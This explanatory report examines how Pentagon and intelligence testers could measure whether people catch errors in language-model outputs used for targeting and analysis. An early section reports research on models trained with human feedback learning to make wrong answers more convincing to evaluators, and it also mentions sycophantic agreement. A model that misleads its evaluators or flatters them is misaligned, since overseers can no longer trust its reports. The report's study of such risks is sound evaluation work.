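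### Does training on human approval make errors harder to spot?

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters approve of wrong answers that sound good, the training rewards the model for sounding good even when it is wrong.

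*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. In one version of the story task, training barely changed how often the model was right, but evaluators accepted 70.2 percent of its wrong answers, up from 46.7 percent before training. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

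The result deserves less weight than it usually gets. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was never given the story. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the trained model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They reran only one of the three setups, without human evaluators, and accept that the general risk is real.

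So the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it may be better evidence about a mistake that a defense contractor could easily make. A company might improve its summarizer using thumbs-up ratings from officers who see the summary but don't open the reports. Those officers, like the scoring model, can reward only what sounds right. A program office could ask vendors what material their raters saw.

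### How to measure the persuasion effect

None of these studies isolates presentation from everything else that makes wrong advice convincing. The persuasion effect is the change in acceptance caused by how advice is presented, with its content and correctness held fixed. For a wrong claim:

Persuasion effect = share who accept it in presentation A − share who accept it in presentation B

Suppose a model concludes that a warehouse stores rocket motors, but the source reports establish only that covered trucks arrive at night. Testers randomly divide 200 analysts into two equal groups and give everyone access to the reports. One group sees the conclusion and three facts in a plain list, and the other sees the same content in a confident paragraph. If 22 of the 100 analysts shown the list accept the conclusion, and 37 of the 100 shown the paragraph do, the persuasion effect is 15 percentage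 points. With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 27.5 points, so a real test would need more analysts or several cases per analyst.

Testers should make the same comparison for a claim that is right. These figures are also invented:

| | Plain list | Confident paragraph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the wrong claim | 22% | 37% | +15 points |
| Accept the right claim | 60% | 80% | +20 points |

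Here the paragraph made analysts more willing to accept any nomination, valid or wrong. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity hardly changed (about 1.0 with the list and 1.2 with the paragraph), but their threshold for objecting rose. If 50 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, staff would accept about 190 more valid targets and 7 or 8 more wrong ones with the paragraph than with the list. A commander might want the extra valid targets badly enough to overlook the extra wrong ones, so testers should report both numbers.

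This design does not test the number of facts, the factor that mattered most in Hackenburg's study. A separate comparison could support the same wrong conclusion with either three facts or twelve. That would measure the effect of selecting evidence as well as presenting it, so testers shouldn't merge its results with those from this design.

### What changes to the interface can do

Designers have proposed several ways to make people think before they accept. The evidence for most of them is thinner than their popularity suggests.

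All of Chanda's physicians committed to a first answer before seeing the model's, and their over-reliance rate was still 35 percent. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the rate would have been higher without this step. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians got the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, but the summary doesn't report a difference between them. Working through the case alone could take most of the time the model was supposed to save. The analyst should also record the first answer where the model can't read it, because a sycophantic model may agree with whatever it sees.

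**Calibrated uncertainty.** A model is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the claims it rates as 70 percent likely are true. None of the trials above varied only the wording of uncertainty, so they don't show how many wrong claims calibrated wording would keep staff from accepting. Marking claims as doubtful can also lead staff to discard good advice. For example, if a model marks 20 claims as doubtful and 8 of them are wrong, staff who discard all 20 lose 12 correct claims. The length of explanations may also matter. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) cites research which found that adjusting length can bring users' trust closer to the model's actual knowledge.

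In Chanda's study, links to sources that seemed to support the model accompanied 93 corrected answers and 15 harmful reversals, so removing the links could lose many of those corrections. It may be better to show the original passage instead of the model's account of it. The University of Maryland summarizes an experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people checked factual claims with either model explanations or search results. People with explanations were much faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse than the baseline when the explanation was wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced over-reliance, but did no better than showing the retrieved evidence. An analyst who reads the evidence therefore loses much of the speed and still won't see a report that the search missed.

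The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded work on conversations that deliberately slow users down. DARPA's *Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions* describes software that would reveal hidden assumptions and ask questions such as "Have you explored other options?", but it gives no measured results. One team announced its contract in February 2024, in *DARPA FACT AIE Award* (2024).

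Malihe Alikhani, who has a project under the DARPA program according to Northeastern University's *Large language models can lie to you*, co-wrote a related paper with İnan and colleagues. They sorted friction into types, such as pausing, asking a question or stating an assumption, and reported that it raised task success in simulated conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and doing household chores. Success at those tasks doesn't show that a tired analyst would catch a planted error. A question that takes 15 seconds to answer would also use up about a fifth of a 72-second decision, and people who see the same question 200 times a day will probably learn to click through it. In the research on prescribing software, prompts to verify had little success.

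Chappidi and colleagues reviewed 113 papers and identified 17 roles that designers give to language models in human decisions. They tried different roles on clinical cases and found that the choice of role can affect both the model's output and the resulting decision. Results from testing a model as a summarizer therefore may not hold when the same model is used for a second opinion.

For targeting, a model's most promising role may be as a critic that counters selective evidence by searching for reports that contradict a draft folder. Researchers on scalable oversight have studied critique and debate in more detail. A critic can also lead staff to reject good advice, because a model instructed to find objections will usually find some. If it objects to all 100 folders in a batch and 95 are sound, staff will either delay valid targets or stop reading the objections.

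## How does the Pentagon test people and software together?

An operational test, with typical users and realistic conditions, could show whether staff using that critic model would delay valid targets or stop reading its objections. A developer could check the model for months without learning this.

### Developmental and operational tests

Developmental testing comes first. The program office and its contractors run these technical tests to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. DoD's guidebook for this stage, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), covers people as well as software. It calls testing critical in human-systems integration (fitting a system to the people who use it), calibrated trust (trust that matches how reliable the system is) and human-machine teaming.

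Operational testing comes later, and an agency independent of the program office runs it. Each military service has its own agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983, oversees testing of the most important programs and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. DoD (2024) sets out the policy and procedures in Instruction 5000.98.

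Operational testers judge whether a system is effective and whether it is suitable. A system is effective if typical users can accomplish the mission with it under realistic conditions. It is suitable if the force can keep it in use, given its reliability, maintenance needs, safety, training requirements and human factors. Both judgments depend partly on the operator, since a confusing display can make a crew miss its target and make the system too hard to learn.

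Testers work from the mission down to the data, and record the plan in a test and evaluation master plan, the subject of Manual 5000.100 by DoD (2024). For a tool that drafts target nominations, the steps might look like this:

1. Mission: give the targeting board valid nominations each morning.
2. Critical operational issue, the question the test must answer: can a targeting cell with this tool deliver them on time?
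3. Measures: the share of nominations that are valid, and the hours they take.
4. Data: reviewers' verdicts on each nomination, and the software's time stamps.

A cell could do well on this test because its staff caught the tool's mistakes or because the tool made none that week. To learn about judgment, testers would need to ask a second question at step 2, such as whether the cell notices when the tool is wrong. Otherwise they won't write a measure for it or collect the data.

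Researchers have complained for years that tests neglect the operator. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed human-systems integration and the testing workforce among the Air Force's shortcomings. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, found that testing had still focused on the technology's performance and reliability, not on how it fits with its operators. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A summarizer could score higher on a benchmark and still make a targeting cell perform worse, for example if its errors became harder to spot.

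### Measuring workload, awareness, trust and usability

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) publishes one framework for human-systems integration testing of AI and another for testing whole systems. Testers in this field mostly rely on questionnaires and simulator methods that psychologists and engineers developed well before language models.

| What testers measure | Common instrument | How it works | What it misses |
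|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | NASA Task Load Index | The user rates six kinds of demand after a task | Whether the effort went into checking |
| Situation awareness | Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique | Testers freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask what is going on | Anything the testers didn't ask about |
| Trust | Trust of Automated Systems Test | The user rates nine statements about the system | Whether trust falls when the system is wrong |
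| Usability | System Usability Scale | The user rates ten statements about the system | Whether the content is right |

The NASA index covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well users think they did. Users rate each factor out of 100, and testers often average the six ratings. In the original version, users also compare the factors in pairs, 15 comparisons in all, so that those that mattered most in the task count for more. An analyst who opens every source report might score 55, while one who approves everything unread might score 15, which a program manager who wants to reduce workload would prefer.

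Pilots have used similar scales for decades. On the Bedford scale, the pilot answers a short series of questions about spare mental capacity to arrive at a workload rating from 1 (insignificant) to 10. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) points out that such ratings reflect the pilot's skill, alertness and judgment as well as the machine, and that nobody has yet developed a rating scale for aircraft with AI. Analysts' ratings have the same problem, since a veteran may report low workload because the tool is good or because the veteran is good at the job.

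The freezing technique comes closest to testing what a person knows. The engineer Mica Endsley designed it to cover three levels of awareness: what is there, what it means, and what will happen next. Suppose a model's summary describes a convoy of fuel trucks, but the source report describes buses. When the simulation freezes, the analyst answers "fuel trucks". If testers compare that answer with the simulation's ground truth, as the technique requires, they learn that the summary misled the analyst. If they compare it with what was on the screen, they mark it correct. The interruptions can change behavior, because people who expect to be quizzed may read more carefully.

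A cheaper method asks people to rate their own awareness. One such questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, combines the ratings like this:

Awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Officers who read a fluent but wrong summary would probably rate their understanding highly, so the score could go up because the model misled them.

The usability scale has a similar weakness. Users rate statements from 1 to 5, and testers turn the ten ratings into a score out of 100. The odd-numbered statements are favorable and the even-numbered ones are unfavorable:

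Score = 2.5 × [sum of (odd ratings − 1) + sum of (5 − even ratings)]

A low score is a useful warning, because people rarely search through source reports when the interface makes it tedious. But a tool could score high because it makes approval very easy.

*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Short, Cady and colleagues) describes an Army effort to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust in armament systems, part of a Pentagon center on calibrated trust that began in 2023. The researchers collected measures from more than 80 soldiers in tabletop exercises, force-on-force exercises, simulations and engineering events. To show calibration, testers would have to compare the soldiers' trust with how often the system was right, ideally case by case. For example, a trust rating of 6 out of 7 is well calibrated if the system is right 95 percent of the time, but badly calibrated if it is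 right 60 percent of the time.

### The manual that leaves out generative AI

The most detailed official rules are in Manual 5000.101, which DoD (2024) issued in December 2024 for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it "mature". The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, such as images tagged "bus" or "missile launcher". The software that draws yellow boxes on Maven's map fits that description, but the model that writes summaries does not. Although it excludes generative AI, the manual defines "hallucination" and tells testers to account for it in their plans.

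The exclusion still allows operational tests of language models, but it leaves testers with no official procedure to follow and program managers with none they must pay for. The manual is still a good guide to how the Pentagon thinks about testing people together with AI, and much of it would apply to language models.

It requires a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming in each system's test plan, and calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. Paragraph 3.3.a.(3) lists what testers must evaluate about the way people and machines fit together. Three items bear on judgment:

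- how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance range;
- whether there is "confidence between the user and the DoD system";
- whether the user can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent a bad outcome.

The last item comes close to measuring whether people catch errors, but like the directive's interface rules, it is better suited to a machine that visibly goes wrong than to a summary that leaves out a report. The second item could even reward over-reliance on the system, because officers who accept its every recommendation are presumably confident in it.

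The same list includes workload, defined as how much work the system can handle, so testers could satisfy that item without asking an operator anything. The manual's two example criteria for an adequate test are how diverse the test data are and how closely they resemble the real environment. A similar criterion for people might be how many operators took part and how much experience they had.

The manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that they never share with developers, and the set must allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. This set is meant for testing the model, but it would also be very useful for testing human judgment. Testers could add a false report or two, keep the correct answers on file, and check whether the staff notice what is wrong.

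### Tests of the model alone

Researchers have begun to fill the gap that the manual leaves. Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025), in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, reviewed academic and industry practice for officials who buy language models. What those officials can test depends on how much they can see and how often they can look:

| How the agency gets the model | What testers can see | When they can test |
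|---|---|---|
| Builds it in-house | Everything, including training data | Throughout its life |
| Fine-tunes a ready-made model, meaning trains it further on its own data | Only what went into the fine-tuning | At intervals |
| Buys a finished product | Inputs and outputs | Once, before accepting it |

Their example of the third case is a small drone for searching disaster sites, which uses a built-in language model to turn text messages into commands. The agency can't alter the model and doesn't know what data the developer trained it on, so it tests the drones before placing a large order.

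Testers install the software, load the model and a set of test cases, write the prompts and assess the answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues stress that the wording of a prompt affects the result, and that a model can respond differently to the same input. This complicates tests with people, because if 20 analysts each type their own question, they may see 20 different summaries, and testers can't tell whether one analyst overlooked an error or was never shown it. The procedure ends when testers have assessed the quality of the model's answers, so it doesn't test what readers do with them.

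Military benchmarks have the same limit. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* put GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in charge of simulated nations for 90 crises in three regions. It counted how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets and scored the civilian casualties each choice would risk. All three models attacked civilian objects. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty score rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

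Much stronger models have since replaced these three, so the numbers say little about current systems. The method remains useful for comparing models and for finding situations in which they go wrong. It can't rank them by how many bad strikes would get past a human reviewer, because that depends on a second number:

Bad strikes approved = bad strikes proposed × (1 − share that people catch)

Suppose LLaMA's civilian targets were obvious, such as an open market, and reviewers caught 95 percent of them. About 0.17 per simulation would get through. If Gemini's were subtle, such as a clinic mislabeled as a barracks in a report, and reviewers caught 10 percent, 0.81 would get through. Nearly five times as many civilian targets would get through with Gemini, even though it has the better benchmark score. These catch rates are invented, and the real ones can't be measured by benchmarking a model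 alone.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The best-publicized US military tests of people using AI planning tools are the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, software companies and an Air Force team spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools with battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during operations.

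In the first sprint, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then through a similar one with the new prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no increase in mistakes. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since everyone used the prototypes second. The test could have ruled this out by having half of the crews start with the prototypes.

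The second sprint, in July 2025, covered a task the Air Force calls "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for a target. The final demonstrations compared human-only teams with human-machine teams on speed, quantity and quality, according to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The third sprint, in September, added Canadian and British personnel and harder problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports its results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

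| | Second sprint | Third sprint |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of options valid |
| AI tools | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute; 97% valid for the best tool |
| Validity compared with people | "On par", by the official account | About twice as high for the best tool |
| How often crews accepted an invalid option | No published figure | No published figure |

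Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, was less upbeat about the second sprint than the official account was. He told reporters that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that picked a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Both accounts could be true, because people's options also contained errors. But to catch that mistake, an operator has to know about infrared sensors and check the forecast, and getting a list in eight seconds doesn't encourage either.

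The number of solutions makes the problem worse. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley reports that 70 percent of one tool's solutions were valid before a proposed fix. At that rate, each problem would come with about 90 invalid solutions. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 6,000 would need 50 hours. In practice, the software would have to rank the solutions, and the crew would judge only the top few.

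The 97 percent figure from the third sprint needs several qualifications. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave most of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The figure is for the best tool, whose developers had reformatted every spreadsheet and document in the briefing package beforehand. The operators got the same package, about 20 pages, and had an hour to solve unfamiliar problems while deliberately put under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment used unclassified approximations of the data operators normally work with, and none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

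The simulation also left out weather, except when organizers manually announced its effects, such as a closed airfield. So the third sprint is weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described.

Even if 97 percent of options were valid, about a quarter of all lists of ten would contain at least one invalid option, assuming errors were independent. Models have improved since, so the share is probably smaller now. But people may also have become less likely to notice the remaining errors, judging by research on highly reliable automation.

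The published comparison also sets options from machines against options from people, but in real use a crew would choose among the machine's options, and testing that choice matters most for judgment. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point, which suggests that at least some operators edited them. Henley reports that trust rose during the event, which would be good if it rose most for the most reliable tools, but the account doesn't show how trust changed for each tool.

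The Air Force has continued the series. U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describe a larger wargame that combined several tools. In a two-week run that the Air Force announced in September 2026, a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that workload data supported the idea that air and space operators face the same decision problems. Workload data measure how hard operators find the work, but they don't show whether operators catch mistakes.

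### When people hand over a decision

DARPA has studied whether people are willing to let a machine decide for them. Its In the Moment program, which began in 2022, deals with battlefield triage, where medics must choose whom to treat first and experts often disagree. Researchers build algorithms that imitate the priorities of particular human decision-makers. Under DARPA's evaluation plan, medical professionals read decisions by people and algorithms without knowing who or what made them, then say which decision-makers they would trust.

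It is useful to hide whether a person or a computer made the decisions, because this separates trust in the decisions from feelings about computers. The design also suits cases with no single right answer, such as weighing civilian harm against military advantage. But it tests whether someone would delegate after reading a record of past decisions, whereas an officer who approves targets one at a time hasn't formally delegated anything and still has to notice any target that is wrong.

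People may also delegate differently from how they say they would. The War Zone describes an older DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter jets, in which a pilot switched the assistant off before it could help, convinced it would be dangerous. Testers could separate sensible refusals from algorithm aversion by recording each such choice and whether the assistant's advice would have been right.

### Fewer independent testers

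Tests with people cost more than benchmarks because someone has to recruit crews, write scenarios and decide which answers are correct. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from about 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon said the change would save more than $300 million a year and remove duplicated work.

The cut reduces outside scrutiny of the services' test plans and results, but it needn't reduce the number of trials, because the services' own agencies still run them. Outside scrutiny is especially important for tests of judgment, because a service that wants a tool quickly has little reason to add a test that could embarrass its own officers. The same office wrote Manual 5000.101 less than six months before it lost half its staff. The remaining staff will have to write the missing procedures for generative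 AI unless someone else takes over the job.

### Which parts of judgment get measured

Of the six properties of judgment, testers currently measure time best. In DASH, they timed crews to the minute and collected data on their workload under pressure. The manual covers whether people understand the system's limits, at least for the kinds of AI within its scope. The freezing technique can show whether people have adequate information if testers ask about facts that the summary left out.

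The other three get much less attention. The human-only teams in DASH showed how crews plan without AI, but the Air Force's accounts don't mention operators recording their own view before seeing the machine's recommendation. Neither those accounts nor the manual's list of human-machine measures addresses what happens to someone who refuses a recommendation. The largest omission is whether people respond differently to right and wrong advice. The evaluators could probably have measured this in DASH with little extra work, since they had already judged which options were valid and needed only to record which ones the crews accepted.

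## How can judgment be tested in intelligence analysis when the truth is unknown?

The evaluators of the Air Force's DASH sprints could work out whether a weapon suited a target. An intelligence analyst might have to judge whether a general will send a brigade across a river this week, and the general may not have decided yet. Suppose intercepted orders point to an attack, but the fuel trucks haven't moved and an informant says the orders are a bluff. If the analyst gives a 70 percent chance of a crossing and nothing happens, the judgment could still have been sound, because about three in ten events given a 70 percent chance should not happen.

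Careful wording can make analysts' judgments easier to test. According to *The Limits of Intuition* in War on the Rocks, the Defense Intelligence Agency has its analysts assess events, actions or behavior instead of mental states, and give absolute probabilities ("likely") instead of relative ones ("more likely"). For example, testers can eventually find out whether a brigade crossed a river, but probably never whether its general had become "more hostile".

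### What the analytic standards require

US intelligence agencies already grade analysis on its reasoning. Their rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The directive lists nine standards of "tradecraft". Four of them matter most when a language model does the summarizing:

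- **Sourcing:** analysts describe how credible their sources are, including how old the information is and whether someone may be deceiving them.
- **Uncertainty:** they give the likelihood of an event and explain what makes them unsure.
- **Evidence and inference:** they separate what the reports contain from their own assumptions and judgments.
- **Alternatives:** they assess other plausible explanations.

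The directive also assigns numbers to probability words. "Likely" and "probable" both mean 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" means 80 to 95, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and logic are, so an analyst can have high confidence that an event has a roughly even chance of happening. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

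Testers can use these standards only if different raters apply them in much the same way. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) gave two hours of training to 15 humanities graduates who had experience marking essays. The graduates then scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a lightly adapted version of ODNI's scoring guide. The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports.

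The reliability of a single rater's scores was 0.37, which counts as poor. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. Dropping the item on charts and other visuals raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, nearly as much as doubling the number of raters would have. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) reports that ODNI's procedure also uses three people, two who agree on a score and a third who checks it. Nobody outside the agencies knows how reliable that procedure is on real intelligence reports, which are harder to grade than the ones in this study.

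Raters can also agree and be wrong. Some of Marcoci's raters complained of "box-ticking", and one described a report that scored highly for its clear message without answering the question. Even the item on accuracy doesn't compare a report with the facts. Its three levels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", so a false statement can score well if it is plain enough. A language model can easily produce the outward signs of good tradecraft, such as an "Assumptions" heading. In Air University's research question *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff asks how anyone could verify that a model really meets the standards.

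### Historical cases and invented ones

When the truth about a current case is unknown, testers can use an old case that has since been settled. *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), from the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, describes a suitable one. Before the 2003 Iraq war, virtually all US information on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Testers could disguise the case by changing the country and the weapon, give analysts the reports available at the time, and count how many ask whether the reports share a source.

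Disguising a case keeps participants from using regional knowledge that a real analyst would use, and some will recognize the case anyway. Testers may also favor famous failures. If the source turns out to have lied in most cases, the most suspicious participants will score best, including those who would reject good sources at work.

A language model makes this much worse because its training data probably include the official inquiry, memoirs and years of newspaper articles about the case. Its summary might cast doubt on Curveball because the answer was in that data. The model, and any analyst who simply agreed with it, would then do very well on the test but might still miss a fabricator in a new case. Changing the names may not help, because the model can recognize the case from the pattern of events.

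Testers have a few ways to deal with this:

- Give the model the disguised background without the reports that bear on the answer. If it still beats chance over several cases, it probably remembers them.
- Change a decisive fact, so that the remembered answer is wrong.
- Use cases that closed after the model's training data end, and turn off web search. Each new model then needs new cases.

Testers can avoid most of these problems by writing the case themselves. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes cases of this type that IARPA developed, in which the text contains everything needed to reach the answer. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) used a set of 10 documents about possible terrorist activity to compare language models with untrained people recruited online. It scored both groups on the relevant facts they extracted and on how well their hypotheses matched an answer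 key.

Invented cases are usually tidier than real files, which are mostly irrelevant material and may lack the one report that would settle the question. A small case also doesn't show what happens when an analyst relies on a model to search 300 documents, because anyone can read 10 without help. Testers could add irrelevant reports and include some questions that the file can't answer, where the right response is to say so.

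### Forecasts scored later

Nobody can remember the answer to a question about next month. Testers can record analysts' probabilities, wait, and calculate the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst gives each of ten events a 70 percent chance and seven of them happen. The table shows how the score changes if a model's summary alters the analyst's wording and readers take the new wording at face value.

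| Wording | Probability | Seven events that happen | Three that don't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Roughly even chance" | 50% | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 0.25 |
| "Likely" | 70% | 0.09 each | 0.49 each | 0.21 |
| "Almost certain" | 97% | 0.0009 each | 0.9409 each | 0.28 |

The stronger wording makes a useful forecast worse than always answering 50 percent. But on any single event, the 97 percent forecast has a seven in ten chance of scoring better, so testers need many questions to tell good judgment from luck.

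Forecasts also work poorly for some targeting questions. If aircraft destroy a launcher on Tuesday, nobody learns whether it would have fired on Wednesday. Analysts may never learn whether a compound was a command post.

### Blind ratings and the IARPA programs

Experts can rate the reasoning in a report even if nobody ever learns the answer, but they shouldn't know whether a model helped. The main danger is that they reward polished writing, which language models produce in quantity. One of Marcoci's raters felt that the scoring guide "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Testers could put every report into the same plain format, then ask the raters to guess which analysts had help from a model. If they guess better than chance, the ratings weren't fully blind.

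Raters may also disagree more about a model's writing than about essays. Nias and colleagues had people rate model outputs and found agreement of 0.04 to 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters agreed least on how uncertain the output seemed, though most pairs of raters had few items in common.

IARPA built blind-rating methods into its REASON program, which began in 2023. IARPA's *REASON* page compares the program's software to a grammar checker that comments on evidence and reasoning instead of grammar. Analysts already have structured techniques for checking evidence and reasoning, but HSToday reports that they don't use them widely because many take a lot of time.

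IARPA's *REASON BAA Amendment 2 QandA*, its answers to prospective bidders, describes the tests. In one, the software reads a draft and lists up to eight pieces of evidence the draft missed, drawn from a collection covering at least 25 years of news from at least 20 outlets. Testers search the collection by hand, add anything better that the competing systems find, and compare each system's list with the best possible one. In the final exam of each phase, people write reports individually, and raters score them on sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy; IARPA told bidders that being persuasive is different from being well reasoned.

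One bidder doubted that there would be enough reports to compare people with and without the software, and IARPA deferred the details to a later test plan. The doubt was reasonable, because testers would need about 63 reports per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of half a standard deviation, even if the ratings were perfectly reliable. Dividing 63 by the reliability that Marcoci and colleagues found gives about 103 reports per group with three raters and 172 with one. Adding raters may be cheaper than adding analysts.

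IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on REASON, but no results appear to be public. An earlier IARPA program, CREATE, did produce a published result. *The SWARM Platform* reports that the University of Melbourne's system improved the quality of analysis by over one standard deviation "in the right conditions". A gain of one standard deviation would lift an average report above about 84 percent of unaided ones. The Melbourne team was testing its own system, though, and because that system relied on crowdsourcing and structured techniques, the result is better evidence about collaboration than about language models.

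Studies of working analysts using language models are small. In *VisPile* (2025), six analysts from US intelligence agencies each spent an hour exploring a set of documents with a tool built on a language model. They mostly tried the features that reduced how much they had to read, and one analyst trusted the model more than themselves to find information in a large dataset. The sessions showed what the analysts liked, but not whether they reached better conclusions.

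*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found that none of the papers it reviewed tested whether AI-assisted intelligence made decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated. Only one rigorously evaluated the quality of reports. In that study, models could draft structured reports for the simpler stages of work, but none wrote an acceptable report on complex questions such as who was behind an attack. Newer models may well do better.

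### Tests for summaries

Testers can check a summary against its source reports even when they cannot check the judgment based on it, such as a prediction that a general will attack.

Testers could use a file of 12 reports in which one agency disagrees with the rest. Directive 203 requires analysts to tell their customers about significant differences of this kind. One group of analysts would get only the reports, a second would also get a faithful summary, and a third would get the reports with a summary that leaves out the dissent. Testers would then ask everyone whether the agencies disagree and how likely an attack is. If 80 of 100 analysts with only the reports mention the disagreement, but only 25 of 100 with the incomplete summary do, the omission and analysts' reliance on the summary have lowered the rate by 55 percentage points. The group with the faithful summary shows how many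 analysts overlook a dissent even when the summary includes it. Testers should let analysts open the reports but not require it, since the analysts who tried VisPile liked not having to read.

A summary can also count one source twice. Suppose two agencies interviewed the same informant, and the model writes that "two sources" confirm an attack. An analyst starts at even odds and thinks the informant's story is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if one isn't. Counting the story once raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, while counting it twice raises them to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. In the directive's terms, the analyst's judgment moves from "likely" to "very likely" without any new evidence. Testers can ask analysts how many independent sources they have and compare their answers with the file.

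Testers could check whether analysts notice a strengthened probability word by changing "likely" to "almost certain" in some summaries and to "probable" in others. The directive treats "probable" as a synonym for "likely", so analysts who object to both changes are reacting to any difference in wording. Testers should also ask analysts to state the probability as a number, because people can repeat a word without noticing what it implies. A subtler test would use summaries that confuse confidence with likelihood, such as one that changes high confidence in an even chance of attack to "high confidence" in an attack.

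Software could catch some of these errors. RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* describes a benchmark of claims that can be checked against their source reports. Such a check should catch a strengthened word but would miss an omitted dissent. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) planted defects in cybersecurity reports by removing assumptions and replacing words such as "because" with vaguer ones, then tested whether language models found them. Testers could use the same method on people. No published experiment seems to have measured how often intelligence analysts notice an omission in a model's summary.

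### How a doubtful report becomes a settled fact

If nobody catches an error in a summary, any remaining signs of doubt about it can disappear before it reaches a commander. The example below is invented.

| Document | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Source report | A driver heard from a cousin that the warehouse probably holds rocket motors | Nothing |
| Model's summary | A source reports rocket motors in the warehouse | The cousin and "probably" |
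| Target folder | Function: missile component storage | The reliance on one source, unless someone opens the link |
| Commander's brief | Validated missile storage site | Any sign of doubt |

Suppose a building passes validation as a missile store. The commander considers the families next door, picks a smaller bomb and delays the strike until the street is empty. This is real judgment, but it assumes the building holds missiles, and it might hold medical supplies instead. A test that covered only the commander's decision would record it as careful in either case.

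In the similar case of Curveball, IARPA notes that evidence of the fabrications never reached policymakers, so they couldn't take it into account however carefully they deliberated.

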